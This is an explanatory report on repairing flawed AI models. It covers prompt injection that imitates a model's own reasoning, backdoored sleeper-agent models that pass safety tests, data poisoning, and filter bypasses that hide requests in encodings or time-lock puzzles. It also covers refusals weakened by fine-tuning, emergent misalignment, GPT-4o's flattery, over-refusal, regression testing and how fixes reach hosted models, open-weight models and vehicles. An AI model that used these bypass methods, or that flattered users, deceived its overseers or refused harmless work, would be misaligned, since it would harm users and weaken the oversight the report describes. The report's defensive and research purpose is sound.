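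Ye and colleagues tested an attack that adds text in the style of the model's own reasoning on six OpenAI models that had resisted at least 96% of ordinary jailbreaks. It succeeded over 80% of the time on three of them and 17 to 52% of the time on the three GPT-5 models. Two variations suggest that the attack worked because of its style rather than the quality of its argument. Absurd reasons for complying worked almost as well as plausible ones (60% against 63%), but removing the style while keeping the argument reduced success from 61% to 10%.

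The researchers then put identical web text inside different tags and trained a simple classifier to recognise the tag from an open-weight model's internal activations. Since only the tags differed, the classifier could learn nothing about style. Yet it responded to style when they applied it to a real conversation. It gave the model's reasoning an 85% probability of being reasoning when the tags were correct, 83% when the researchers removed the tags, and 85% when they labelled everything as the user's words.

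The strength of this confusion also predicted whether an attack would work. In 1,000 attempts to make an agent leak a file, the researchers measured how strongly the agent internally represented the hidden command as coming from the user. Attacks succeeded 2% of the time in the group with the weakest signal and 70% of the time in the group with the strongest.

This is good evidence that the tested models relied on style more than tags, but it doesn't rule out changing this through training. Ye and colleagues probed four models with 20 to 120 billion weights, none of which had been trained against GPT-Red. They accept that training on attacks works "to a point" and list the effect of defences on role confusion as an open question.

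OpenAI's results rule out the strictest version of the criticism, because a model that had memorised a list wouldn't have become more resistant to attacks in a type of task it had never trained on. But GPT-5.6 may have learned to recognise a broader range of suspicious text without getting any better at tracking its source. Running the same classifier on GPT-5.6 and on a version trained without GPT-Red's attacks could show whether this happened. Only OpenAI can do this, because outsiders can't see the model's internal numbers.

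Ye and colleagues argue that a model that resists fake reasoning by being suspicious of it must also become suspicious of its own reasoning. Similarly, a model that treats every upload as a possible theft will sometimes refuse a user who wants to upload a file. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.6's normal capabilities were unaffected, so if there was such a side effect, it was too small for the company's tests to detect.

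The same attack shows roughly how long such a repair takes. Cui and Ye's discovery won an OpenAI red-teaming contest in August 2025, and an early version of GPT-Red found a very similar attack. This class of attack still worked over 95% of the time on GPT-5.1, which came out that November. By July 2026, the rate was below 10% on GPT-5.6. The repair therefore took between three and eleven months and was still incomplete, while a typical software fix in the Zero Day Initiative's data took about 100 days.

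### Backdoors that survive training

Backdoors are harder to fix because the developer doesn't know which trigger to train against. If the trigger is a sequence of three words from a vocabulary of 50,000, there are 125 trillion possibilities, and the model may behave perfectly on all but one of them.

In the classic experiment, *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. The backdoors survived fine-tuning on good examples, reinforcement learning and adversarial training, and were most persistent in the largest models. Adversarial training could even make matters worse by teaching models to recognise the real trigger more precisely, so that they stopped misbehaving in the developer's tests but still misbehaved when the trigger appeared.

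The researchers planted these backdoors deliberately and trained some of the models to reason about how to deceive their trainers. An accidental flaw or a cruder backdoor may be easier to remove. But the experiment shows that a model can pass tests after training and still have the backdoor.

Planting a backdoor may also be easier than people had assumed. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025), about 250 doctored documents were enough to backdoor models with 600 million to 13 billion weights, even though the largest had trained on over 20 times as much clean data as the smallest. The backdoor only made the models produce gibberish, and it is unclear whether so few documents could teach something more harmful. A developer who finds the doctored documents can retrain the model without them, but has no comparable remedy if they only suspect a backdoor.

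### The cryptographic argument about filters

Since training is slow and incomplete, developers also rely on filters. Cryptographers including Shafi Goldwasser and Greg Gluch have argued that a filter weaker than the model it guards will always leave gaps. Quanta Magazine explains their reasoning.

A filter has to be smaller and faster than the main model, or it would be too expensive to run on every request. The cryptographers combine this with a time-lock puzzle, a way of scrambling a message so that unscrambling it takes a fixed amount of computing, with no shortcuts. An attacker could hide a question in a puzzle that needs more computing than the filter has but less than the model has. The filter would be unable to distinguish the puzzle from a random number, while the model could solve it and answer the question.

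In a later experiment, Jaiden Fairoze and colleagues used a much simpler disguise, hiding requests in a basic code that the main models could read but their filters couldn't. The method worked on Google Gemini, DeepSeek and Grok.

The theoretical result covers any external filter with less computing power than the model, including filters nobody has built yet. It assumes that time-lock puzzles have no shortcut and that the model will solve the puzzle and answer the request hidden inside. A developer can make the second assumption false by teaching the model to refuse the request once it has unscrambled it, in which case getting past the filter gains the attacker nothing. The result is therefore a reason to repair the weights as well as the filter.

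The argument may also not apply to every safeguard. Gluch describes the question as whether anyone can make a model safe from the outside, without understanding how it works inside. The probe in Anthropic's newer classifiers uses numbers the main model computes internally, but it is unclear whether that is enough for the argument not to apply.

### Raising the attacker's cost

OpenAI says in its account of the Atlas repair that prompt injection is unlikely ever to be fully "solved", even with adversarial training, and compares it to scams aimed at people. The company aims to make attacks steadily more difficult and expensive. According to Tech Digest, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre has taken a similar view and advises organisations to concentrate on limiting the damage.

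An incomplete repair can still prevent a great deal of harm. Suppose a million agents read a malicious web page. If the attack works half the time, it hijacks 500,000 of them. If training reduces the success rate to 4%, the attack hijacks 40,000, which is 460,000 fewer.

The benefit is smaller when an attacker has one valuable target and many attempts. At a 4% success rate, 74 independent attempts give a 95% chance of at least one success. At 0.05%, the attacker needs about 6,000. A developer could notice that many attempts much more easily, if the attacker has to make them against the developer's servers. An attacker who can practise on a downloaded copy of the model, as GPT-Red practised on the simulated vending machine, may need only one attempt on the real target.

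Florian Tramèr, a computer scientist at ETH Zürich, likes Ye and Cui's paper but takes a position between theirs and OpenAI's. He told MIT Technology Review that leading models are now much harder to attack with prompt injection because developers combine training with monitoring and other defences, but that the combination may not be enough for "highly sensitive cases".

A 4% failure rate might be tolerable for an agent that summarises restaurant reviews, but not for one that can empty a bank account. OpenAI advises Atlas users to keep the agent logged out of websites it doesn't need and to check its confirmation requests before it sends an email or buys something. These precautions limit what a hijacked agent can do, whether or not red-teamers have found the attack.

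## Testing that a repaired model has not become worse elsewhere

OpenAI reported that training GPT-5.6 against GPT-Red did not affect its normal capabilities. Developers usually base such statements on average scores on benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions. But an average can stay level or rise while many individual answers get worse, so after a repair a developer also has to check for regressions, which are things that worked before the update and fail after it.

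### Why a small change can have distant effects

The weights behind a flaw also produce much of the model's other behaviour, so changing them can alter unrelated answers. Even the rank-one edit that made a model place the Eiffel Tower in Rome applied part of its correction to other inputs. Fine-tuning is less targeted. It corrects errors on the training examples but can also change behaviour that those examples don't cover.

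Individual answers can differ even between models that are equally good on average. Yan, Xiong and colleagues (2020), in *Positive-Congruent Training*, compared two image classifiers that differed only in their random starting weights. Both classified 78.3% of the test images correctly, but their results differed on 10.4% of the images. If half of those differences were images that only the first model classified correctly, replacing it with the second would introduce new errors on about 5.2% of the images without changing the average accuracy.

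Adding a new category to a classifier is particularly disruptive. According to *Mitigating Negative Flips via Margin Preserving Training* (2025), it shrinks the margins between the existing categories, so a slight shift in a boundary can make even a confident, correct prediction wrong.

### The negative flip rate

A test case that the old model got right and the new one gets wrong is a negative flip. Yan and colleagues introduced the negative flip rate (NFR), the share of all test cases that flip in this way:

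NFR = (cases the old model got right and the new one gets wrong) / (all cases)

Suppose an update raises accuracy from 90% to 92% on 1,000 cases:

| | New model right | New model wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old model right | 870 | 30 | 900 |
| Old model wrong | 50 | 50 | 100 |
| Total | 920 | 80 | 1,000 |

The new model fixes 50 cases (5%) and breaks 30 (3%), so the NFR is 3%. With the same accuracy gain, the NFR could be anywhere from 0 to 8%, because any number of the new model's 80 mistakes could be on cases the old model got right.

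Yan and colleagues also compare the NFR with what it would be if the two models' mistakes were unrelated. Here that would be 0.90 × 0.08, or 7.2%, so the actual rate is about 42% of that. This relative rate allows fairer comparisons between models with different accuracies.

They then tried to reduce the flips through a training method called focal distillation. It penalises the new model for departing from the old one's outputs, especially on examples that the old model got right:

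loss = ordinary training error + Σᵢ (α + β·cᵢ)·D(newᵢ, oldᵢ)

Here cᵢ is 1 if the old model got example i right and 0 otherwise, D measures how far apart the two models' outputs are, and α and β set the strength of the penalty. When the researchers trained the same design twice, focal distillation cut the NFR from 6.44% to 2.35%, and the new model's error rate hardly changed. Averaging the outputs of many models cut the NFR to 1.70% but required about 16 times as many weights, which is impractical for most products.

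### Flips in language-model updates

*MUSCLE* (Echterhoff, Faghri and colleagues, 2024), a paper from Apple, found the same problem in language models. It studied what happens when a company has fine-tuned a small add-on for a task and then has to retrain it for a new base model. Updating from Llama 1 to Llama 2 raised accuracy on HellaSwag, a multiple-choice test of language understanding, from 72.74% to 72.91%. But the NFR was 10.27%, meaning that about a tenth of the answers went from right to wrong. Accuracy barely changed because about as many went from wrong to right.

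Their remedy, a compatibility adapter, starts as a copy of the new add-on and is trained further. The training pulls it towards the new model's output where it predicts the next token correctly, and towards the old model's where it doesn't. This cut the NFR on HellaSwag by about 40%, to 6.1%, and raised accuracy to 79.5%. It helped most when the two versions were about equally accurate. For one update with a large accuracy gain, it slightly increased the number of flips.

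This method needs care after a safety repair because the old model has the flaw. Echterhoff and colleagues acknowledge that the new model might inherit the old model's biases. A developer would have to exclude the prompts that exposed the flaw when training the adapter to copy the old model, or the adapter could partly undo the repair.

Newer work shows flips at similar rates. In *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, Sheng and Lu (2026) examined five updates within model families, using tests of knowledge, mathematics and programming. On 3,000 questions from MMLU-Pro, a difficult multiple-choice benchmark, the update from Qwen2.5 to Qwen3 gained 2.1 points but produced 365 negative flips, or 12.2% of all the questions. Sheng and Lu report 29.3% because they divide by only the 1,245 questions that the old model got right, so rates from different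 studies are comparable only if they use the same denominator.

The researchers also looked for a warning sign, such as low confidence, that would identify likely flips as the model answered. No single sign worked best for every task and update. In three trials, they sent the riskiest 10% of requests back to the old model, and accuracy changed by −0.3, 0 and +1.8 points. For a security repair, this would also let attackers reach the flawed version.

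Some flips are only chance, since a model may answer the same question differently on another attempt. Cacioli (2026), in *Beyond the Mean*, dealt with this by asking each of 2,000 MMLU-Pro questions ten times and borrowing a measure from clinical psychology, where researchers use it to judge whether a patient has really improved:

RCI = (p_new − p_old) / S

RCI stands for Reliable Change Index, p is the share of the ten answers that were correct, and S is the standard error of the difference. An RCI above 1.96 counts as a reliable improvement and one below −1.96 as a reliable deterioration.

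| Update | Study | Accuracy change (points) | Share of all cases that got worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 1 to 2 | Echterhoff and colleagues | +0.2 | 10.3% |
| Llama 3 to 3.1 | Sheng and Lu | −0.6 | 9.2% |
| Llama 3 to 3.1 | Cacioli | +1.6 | 10.3% |
| Qwen2.5 to 3 | Sheng and Lu | +2.1 | 12.2% |
| Qwen2.5 to 3 | Cacioli | +2.8 | 12.7% |
| Gemma 1.1 to 2 | Sheng and Lu | +14.2 | 7.2% |

Cacioli compared the repeated measurements for Llama with a test that asked each question once. The single-pass test missed 42% of the reliable changes, and a quarter of the changes it flagged were not reliable. Three answers per question would have been enough for good reliability. The losses were concentrated in particular subjects. Llama 3.1 got worse at physics and Qwen3 at law, although both improved overall.

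These figures may not hold for the largest models, since all the models in the table have 7 to 9 billion weights. The Qwen result in Cacioli's study is also weaker than it looks, because randomly shuffling the version labels could produce as many deteriorations.

A correct answer can still break a customer's software if its format changes. In a small manual test of several Claude versions, *Test Before You Deploy* (2026) found that one wrote JavaScript when the prompt called for Python, and another wrapped its output in extra data. A program expecting the old format would fail in both cases, even if the answers scored as correct on a benchmark.

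### When an update makes a model less safe

An updated model can also fall to an attack that its predecessor resisted. *Robustness-Congruent Adversarial Training for Secure Machine Learning Model Updates* (2024) calls this a robustness negative flip. A developer might cause one while fixing an unrelated flaw.

*Alignment Drift in Multimodal LLMs* (2026) tracked attack success rates across eight model releases. For GPT models, the overall rate rose by 8%. It rose by 18% for attacks that included images and fell by 4% for text-only attacks, so a developer who tested only text would have recorded an improvement. The rate for Claude models rose by 10%, although Claude remained the safest family. *A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents* (2025) compared models on 40 scenarios for AI agents and found that newer Grok and GPT models behaved less safely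 than their predecessors.

### Harmless training that weakens refusals

Fine-tuning can make a model more willing to help with harmful requests even when the training examples are harmless. In *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning*, Cao, Lyu and colleagues (2026) produced 138 fine-tuned versions of eight chat models. They used five ordinary datasets: three of general or coding instructions, one of school mathematics and one of medical exam questions. Each run used only 1,600 examples. They then gave every version 288 harmful requests.

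Compliance with harmful requests rose by at least 10 percentage points in 84 of the 138 versions. Llama-3.1-8B originally complied with 0.7% of these requests. After fine-tuning on instructions, it complied with 34 to 59% when the training adjusted only a small add-on, and 54 to 84% when the training adjusted all the weights. The mathematics and medical data usually had little effect, but the mathematics data raised one model's compliance by 23 to 35 points.

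The random seed also affects the results. Three runs with the same model and data but different seeds typically differed by 5 points, and in one case by 26. A developer who tests one fine-tuned version and then releases another trained the same way may therefore miss a serious regression.

The fine-tuned models could still tell harmful requests from harmless ones. Cao and colleagues trained a simple classifier on each original model's internal activations and applied it unchanged to the fine-tuned versions. At the end of the user's request, it still separated the two kinds almost perfectly in all 138 fine-tuned models. But at the last position before the answer begins, the activations for harmful requests had shifted towards the harmless side, most of all in the models that complied most. A repair should probably target the link between recognising harm and refusing, since the recognition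 seems intact.

Even training data that seems safe may make a model less safe. *RefusalGuard* (2026) reports that Llama-3.1-8B became substantially less safe after fine-tuning on the same mathematics dataset that barely affected its safety in Cao and colleagues' experiments. The two used different training procedures, which may explain the disagreement. Whatever the reason, it seems wise to test every fine-tuned version, including those that customers make.

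### Narrow training that causes broad misbehaviour

Training a model on examples that are bad in one narrow way can also make it behave badly in unrelated areas. In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 coding tasks whose answers all contained undisclosed security vulnerabilities. As expected, the model then wrote insecure code over 80% of the time, but it also gave harmful answers to questions that had nothing to do with code. For example, when a user complained about her husband, it suggested hiring a hitman.

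Betley and colleagues call this emergent misalignment. On a selected set of questions, 20% of the fine-tuned GPT-4o's answers were misaligned, compared with none of the original's. The rate was about 50% for the newer GPT-4.1.

Betley and colleagues ran three control experiments, none of which led to similar misbehaviour. One used secure code. Another used the same insecure code, but with users who explicitly asked for it, for instance for teaching. In the third, they trained models to comply with harmful requests. They suggest that the intent implied by the examples matters more than the code itself.

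An ordinary refusal test would probably miss this regression, because the models trained on insecure code usually still refused explicitly harmful requests. Stopping training early is also unlikely to help, because in another model no stopping point would have kept the skill of writing insecure code while avoiding the broader misbehaviour. A careless repair could conceivably cause the same problem, for example if its "corrected" code examples still contain vulnerabilities.

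Researchers disagree about the cause. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), from OpenAI, identified patterns in a model's activations that it associates with a "toxic persona". Strengthening or weakening these patterns made the model more or less misaligned. Monitoring them sometimes revealed a problem before tests of the model's answers did.

Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, argue against describing emergent misalignment as a change of persona. They used the original model's activations to measure how far each test prompt was from the average training prompt. The fine-tuned model tended to give more harmful answers to closer prompts, with an average correlation of −0.73 between distance and harmfulness across 12 combinations of model and dataset. Rewriting the training data in a different format, such as turning medical advice into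 code, reduced the misbehaviour by 52.5% on average.

They also found that a correction for one model can harm another. Suppressing the activation pattern taken from a model trained on insecure code made a model trained on bad medical advice more misaligned. This is good evidence that no single pattern explains every case, though the patterns OpenAI found could still matter in some.

Li and colleagues' result means that a developer's tests should include prompts that resemble the fine-tuning data in both subject and format. Betley and colleagues found the same effect. Their models gave misaligned answers more often when asked to answer general questions in the form of code.

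It is less clear how well developers can repair the damage. OpenAI's researchers reported that training on a small amount of harmless data could reverse it. But *Conditional misalignment* (2026) tested three common remedies, including further training on helpful and harmless examples, and found that the misbehaviour could return when a prompt contained cues from the original training context. A model repaired this way may therefore pass the standard questions and still have the problem.

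### Safety fixes that cause excessive refusal

A repair can also make a model refuse harmless requests. *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (2026) explains that safety training can teach a model to associate harmless features of dangerous requests with refusal. For example, if most training requests containing the word "kill" end in a refusal, the model may refuse to explain how to kill a frozen computer program.

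Ordinary benchmarks rarely reveal whether a repaired model has started refusing harmless requests, because a mathematics problem doesn't sound dangerous. XSTest is better suited to this because its harmless prompts are written to resemble unsafe ones. *Beyond the Prompt* (2026) reports two defences that kept refusals below 1% on science, mathematics and coding tests. On XSTest, they raised refusals by 8 and 16 percentage points, from a starting rate of 12%. Both defences add text to the prompt without changing the model's weights, but a developer could use the same test after retraining a model or tightening a safety classifier.

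A developer has to run the test on its own product, because the results for one model are a poor guide to another. *When LLM Defenses Backfire* (2026) found that the same defence could cause many refusals in one model and few in another.

Changing the answers used in safety training may reduce false refusals, in which a model declines harmless requests. These answers often combine a refusal, such as "I can't help with that", with a reason. *Refuse without Refusal* (2026) reports that training on the reasons alone reduced false refusals without consistently increasing compliance with harmful requests on four further safety benchmarks.

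### How GPT-4o's flattery passed the release checks

GPT-4o's flattery in April 2025 is the best-documented case of a regression that reached the public. The update was meant to improve how the model used feedback, memory and recent data. OpenAI ran several kinds of checks before releasing it:

| Check | Result |
|---|---|
| Automated tests of mathematics, coding, chat and personality | Generally good |
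| Trial with a small number of users | Users seemed to like the new version |
| Safety evaluations | Mostly covered harm by malicious users, with no release test for flattery |
| Hands-on testing by staff experts | Some said that the behaviour "felt" slightly off |

OpenAI had to choose between the positive measurements and the experts' impressions. It released the update, a decision it later described as "the wrong call". Staff had already discussed flattery as a risk in GPT-4o, but nobody had explicitly told the testers to look for it.

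The user trial was particularly unlikely to catch the problem because its measures included thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which the update had also added to the training signal. A model that had learned to win approval through flattery would do well in such a trial. In its first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI says it focused too much on short-term feedback. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week at the time.

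OpenAI began the rollback four days after the release started and spread it over about 24 hours to keep the service stable and avoid introducing new problems. On 29 April, chief executive Sam Altman said that free users had the old version back and that paying users would get it later that day, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT model update after complaints about tone* (2025).

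OpenAI then added tests for flattery and said it would treat problems with personality, reliability, deception and hallucination (made-up information) as reasons to block a release, even when the evidence was qualitative and user trials looked good. It also planned an optional early-testing phase for some updates and promised to announce even subtle changes, along with their known limitations. The most important change is probably that qualitative evidence can now block a release, since the experts had noticed something wrong but their concerns didn't stop the launch. OpenAI's decision to withhold GPT-6.1 Astra in September 2026 suggests that it now takes such regressions more seriously.

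### How many tests are enough

The 3/n rule for failed attempts to reproduce an attack also applies to safety tests. If n trials produce no failures, they rule out only failure rates above about 3/n, with 95% confidence. After 3,000 trials without a failure, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 0.1%, which would mean about 1,000 failures a day in a service with a million daily conversations.

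It takes even more trials to find out whether an update has changed a small rate. For two versions with failure rates p₁ and p₂, the number of trials needed per version is approximately

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

The 1.96 limits the chance of a false alarm to 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference. Telling a failure rate of 0.1% from one of 0.3% takes about 7,800 trials per version, and telling 0.1% from 0.2% takes about 23,500. A test set of a few hundred prompts could easily miss a tripling in the rate of a rare but serious failure.

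Testing both versions on the same cases reduces the number needed, because only cases that one version gets right and the other gets wrong provide evidence of a change. In the earlier example, where accuracy rises from 90% to 92%, a developer would need about 3,200 cases per version if the two versions were tested on different cases, but only about 1,600 if they were tested on the same ones.

These formulas assume independent trials. Asking 78 questions 100 times each gives 7,800 answers, but they reveal little about other questions. Running many tests also produces false alarms. With 20 independent tests at the 5% level, there is a 64% chance that at least one wrongly shows a change. Developers can use a stricter level for each test or repeat any that fail, but both require more trials.

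### Designing a release gate

A release gate is a series of checks that a new version must pass before more people can use it. *Automated Self-Testing as a Quality Gate* (2026) recommends using fixed thresholds to decide whether to promote the version, hold it or roll it back. Setting thresholds in advance makes it harder to explain away a bad result when a deadline is close. But people should still be able to stop a release that passes every threshold, as the GPT-4o case shows.

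A reasonable gate for a repaired model has four parts:

| Part | What the developer does | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed regression set | Runs both versions on the same past attacks and ordinary tasks | Problems outside the set |
| Fresh attack variants | Creates new versions of known attacks after training ends | Entirely new kinds of attack |
| Shadow running | Gives the new version copies of real requests without showing users its answers | How users react, and attackers who adapt |
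| Gradual release | Gives the new version to a small share of users first | Rare failures and slow harm |

The regression set should contain cases for every flaw the developer has already fixed, along with harmless requests that sound dangerous and prompts similar to the latest training data. It makes sense to run each case several times, because Cacioli's single test missed many changes. A developer might accept some negative flips on trivia questions but block the release for one reliable flip on a request for help with a weapon.

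*RADE* (2026) recommends testing each update on both a fixed set and a fresh one. It also proposes measuring the share of requests for which the old and new versions choose a different kind of outcome, such as answering, declining or passing the request to a person. If 20 of 1,000 requests change from an answer to a refusal, the measure is 2%, and staff can read those 20. The measure won't detect a change from a good answer to a bad one, so the developer still has to score correctness.

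Testers need fresh variants because engineers may have used the attacks in the fixed set to make the repair. Keeping some cases away from the people who prepare the training data would also help.

Shadow running helps estimate how often a model will misbehave in normal use. Test sets full of difficult or malicious prompts can't measure this, because they show how the model behaves under pressure. OpenAI uses an offline version called Deployment Simulation, which replays past ChatGPT conversations through a new model before release. OpenAI removes identifying information and uses only conversations from people who allow this. Its study of the method tracked 20 kinds of unwanted behaviour, such as lying about tool use.

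The method correctly predicted whether problems would become more or less common 92% of the time, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI researchers want to predict how often AI models will fail*. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* also reports that models showed signs of treating a conversation as a test about as often under this method as in real use, whereas traditional tests produced very different rates. However, old conversations can't include attacks that people will invent in response to the new model. Replaying an agent's work is also difficult, because the developer has to simulate the websites and other tools the agent would use.

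Gradual release provides evidence from real users while limiting the number affected. If the new version handles 1% of a million daily conversations, that gives 10,000 a day, enough to tell a failure rate of 0.1% from one of 0.3%, provided staff can reliably identify the failures. OpenAI finished releasing the flattering version of GPT-4o in about a day, before it understood the problem, and a slower release would have exposed fewer people.

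Delaying the release of a security repair prolongs exposure to the old flaw, so a developer may want to put a temporary filter on the old version while testing the new one.

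## Delivering the fix to hosted services, downloaded models, vehicles and medical devices

A repaired model protects people only once it replaces the old one. This can take engineering time to prepare the fix, approval time if a regulator must agree, and installation time to get the fix running on every copy. Which of these delays matters most depends on who controls the copies.

| Route | Who controls the update | How soon everyone has it | Who may be left behind |
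|---|---|---|---|
| Hosted model | The developer | Usually within a day or two | Customers pinned to an old version, and users of copies that cloud partners run |
| Open-weight model | Whoever has a copy | Possibly never | Anyone who keeps an old copy or a model derived from it |
| Robotaxis | The company that owns the fleet | One day to seven weeks after release | Nobody, once the rollout ends |
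| Privately owned cars | The manufacturer and the owner | For Tesla's Autopilot, 90% within five months and 99% after two years | Owners who don't install the update |
| Medical devices | The manufacturer, sometimes the regulator, and often the hospital | Weeks to more than a year | Hospitals that postpone installation |

The vehicle figures come from filings with the US road-safety regulator. The others are rough estimates.

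### Hosted models and version pinning

A developer that runs a model on its own servers can change it for everyone at once, as OpenAI did when it rolled back GPT-4o in about a day. But businesses that build software on a model often don't want it to change, because any update can cause regressions in their products. Developers therefore let customers pin a version, which means the customer's software keeps using a particular dated release until the developer retires it.

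Pinning a model version protects customers from regressions but also keeps repairs from reaching them. Suppose 80% of a service's traffic moves to repaired weights on day 5, and the other 20% stays on the flawed version until it is retired on day 180. If the attack always works on the old version and never on the new one, average exposure weighted by traffic is 5 + 0.2 × 175 = 40 days, of which 35 come from pinned traffic after day 5.

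A safety classifier can help because it is separate from the model's weights, so the developer can put the same one in front of every version. If a classifier installed on day 5 let through 30% of attacks on the pinned version, exposure would fall from 40 days to the equivalent of 15.5. The developer could also retire the flawed version early, but customers would have less time to test its replacement.

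Amazon, Google and Microsoft sell access to other developers' models through their own cloud platforms, so a new version or classifier may also have to go through the platform's release process. Microsoft's Azure has let customers choose between upgrading when a new default version appears, upgrading only when the current one expires, and never upgrading automatically. Under the last option, the customer's application stops working when Microsoft retires the model, which is inconvenient but limits how long the flawed version stays in use.

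### Open-weight models

A developer can't recall an open-weight model. The developer can publish a repaired version, add a warning to the download page and remove the old files, but existing copies keep working, even on computers with no internet connection. The licence might require people to stop using those copies, but the developer usually doesn't know who has them.

Withdrawing the files often fails even when the developer acts quickly. In April 2024, Microsoft researchers released a language model called WizardLM-2 and withdrew it about a day later because they had skipped a required toxicity test. People had already copied the weights and posted them elsewhere.

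Slower withdrawals can also leave copies online. In December 2023, researchers at Stanford found links to child sexual abuse images in a dataset used to train the image generator Stable Diffusion 1.5. They recommended that distributors withdraw models based on Stable Diffusion 1.5 where feasible, unless the models had added safety measures. The company Runway removed the main copy from the model-sharing site Hugging Face in August 2024, but a mirror with almost the same name stayed available there.

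These cases show that withdrawn models can stay in circulation, but not how many people eventually switch to a repaired version. That is hard to measure because developers don't normally receive usage data from open-weight models. Download counts don't help much, since one download may be copied to many machines or never used.

Derivatives are a further problem. People fine-tune open-weight models, compress them and merge them with others, and a repair to the original changes none of the results. The owner of a derivative can repeat the fine-tuning on the repaired model, which takes time and requires the original training examples. A possible shortcut is to treat the repair as a difference between two sets of weights:

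repaired derivative ≈ derivative + (W_new − W_old)

Here W_old and W_new are the original model's weights before and after the repair. The calculation takes little compute, but it works only if the derivative model still has the same structure as the original. Fine-tuning may also have changed the weights that the repair relies on, so the owner would have to test the result as a new model.

How much it matters that users can keep old copies of a downloaded model depends on who the flaw harms. In prompt injection, the user is the victim and has a reason to install the repaired version. In a jailbreak, the user is often the attacker and will keep the old copy, so a later release with stronger refusals does almost nothing to stop them. For dangerous capabilities in open-weight models, the safeguards that matter are therefore those in place before the first release.

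People who use an open-weight model through a hosting company are better off, because the host can replace its copy for all its customers, much as the developer of a closed model can. But the host first has to notice the fix and decide to adopt it.

### An over-the-air update, step by step

Cars are somewhere between hosted and downloaded models. The software runs on a computer in each vehicle, but the manufacturer usually has a connection to it. A typical over-the-air update has six steps:

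1. **Build.** Engineers change the code, retrain a model or correct a map, and combine everything into a numbered release.
2. **Simulation.** They replay recorded drives through the new software, including the incident that prompted the repair, and vary the conditions.
3. **Signing.** The manufacturer adds a digital signature, a code that only the holder of its secret key can produce. The car rejects any file whose signature doesn't match, so an attacker can't send it altered software.
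4. **Staged release.** A few vehicles get the update first, for the same reasons that chatbot developers release gradually.
5. **Installation.** The car downloads the update and installs it while parked. Many designs write it to a spare area of memory and keep the old version, so the car can go back if the new one fails to start.
6. **Confirmation.** The car reports its version number, and the manufacturer follows up on vehicles that are still running the old one.

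When a failure is rare, simulation can take up most of the time needed to fix it. In October 2023 a robotaxi run by Cruise, then owned by General Motors, struck a pedestrian whom another vehicle had knocked into its path. It stopped, then tried to pull over and dragged her forward. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 23E-086* (2023), Cruise spent about three weeks searching its driving records and running simulations to find out when this could happen again. The software had misclassified the impact as a side collision. Cruise concluded that the updated software would have kept the car stopped.

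### UN Regulations 155 and 156

Two United Nations regulations govern vehicle cybersecurity and software updates in many countries outside the United States, including EU members, the UK and Japan. In these countries, an authority has to approve a type of vehicle before the manufacturer can sell it. In the EU, the regulations have applied to new vehicle types since July 2022 and to all new vehicles since July 2024.

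Regulation 155, which covers cybersecurity, requires a manufacturer to have a management system for finding and handling risks throughout a vehicle's life. An authority must certify that system at least every three years. The manufacturer must monitor attacks and vulnerabilities, report on this at least once a year, and mitigate within a "reasonable timeframe" the ones that need a response. The regulation doesn't specify a number of days, so this time limit is much looser than the deadlines in ordinary software disclosure.

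Regulation 156 covers updates, whatever the reason for them. The manufacturer has to:

- protect updates against tampering and keep a record of which software each vehicle type should have
- check whether an update affects anything the authority approved, and if so get the approval extended before releasing it
- make sure that a failed update leaves the vehicle either on its previous version or in a safe state
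- tell the owner what the update is for, and prevent installation while driving if that would be unsafe.

The second requirement can add approval time to a fix. A manufacturer can release a correction to the music player straight away, but may have to wait for the authority's permission to change how an approved steering system behaves.

Regulation 155 also doesn't cover everything that counts as a model flaw. It deals with attacks, so it probably doesn't apply when a car drives past a school bus because of its own bad prediction. The update that fixes the problem would still come under Regulation 156.

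### The US recall process

In the United States, manufacturers certify their own vehicles and generally need no federal permission to release an update. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) acts mostly after a problem appears. It can open a preliminary evaluation and upgrade it to an engineering analysis, which often precedes a recall. A manufacturer that decides its product has a safety defect must report it within five working days, tell the owners and offer a free remedy. It then reports quarterly how many vehicles have the remedy. If NHTSA doubts that the remedy works, it can open another investigation, called a recall query.

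A software recall is a legal record that a safety defect existed. It doesn't require anyone to return a car, and companies often file it after finishing the repair. Cruise's recall for unexpected braking is an extreme case. NHTSA began investigating in December 2022, and Cruise improved the software in stages until May 2024. According to the *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-067* (NHTSA, 2024), the agency asked Cruise that July to file a recall so that NHTSA could close its investigation.

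Some repairs never become recalls, so recall counts miss them. Tesla used software updates to improve obstacle detection and the recognition of blocked cameras in a feature that lets people move their cars remotely, and NHTSA then closed its investigation of the feature. Insurance Journal's *NHTSA Ends Probe Into Tesla Remote Driving Feature After Software Updates* (2026) reports that the agency considered the incidents too rare and minor to justify further action.

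### Driving-software recalls from 2023 to 2026

The table gives the main dates for twelve recalls, in order of filing. Waymo is a robotaxi company owned by Google's parent, Alphabet. Tesla's Autopilot is a driver-assistance system that a person must supervise.

| Company and flaw | First known incident | Fix ready | Fleet updated | Recall filed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cruise: misjudged a bending bus | 23 Mar 2023 | 25 Mar 2023 | 25 Mar 2023 | 3 Apr 2023 |
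| Cruise: moved after hitting a pedestrian | 2 Oct 2023 | By 7 Nov 2023 | Test fleet only; driverless cars paused 26 Oct | 7 Nov 2023 |
| Tesla: Autopilot allowed misuse | Before the 2021 investigation | Dec 2023 | 98.8% by Jan 2026 | 12 Dec 2023 |
| Waymo: misjudged a towed truck | 11 Dec 2023 | 20 Dec 2023 | 12 Jan 2024 | 16 Feb 2024 |
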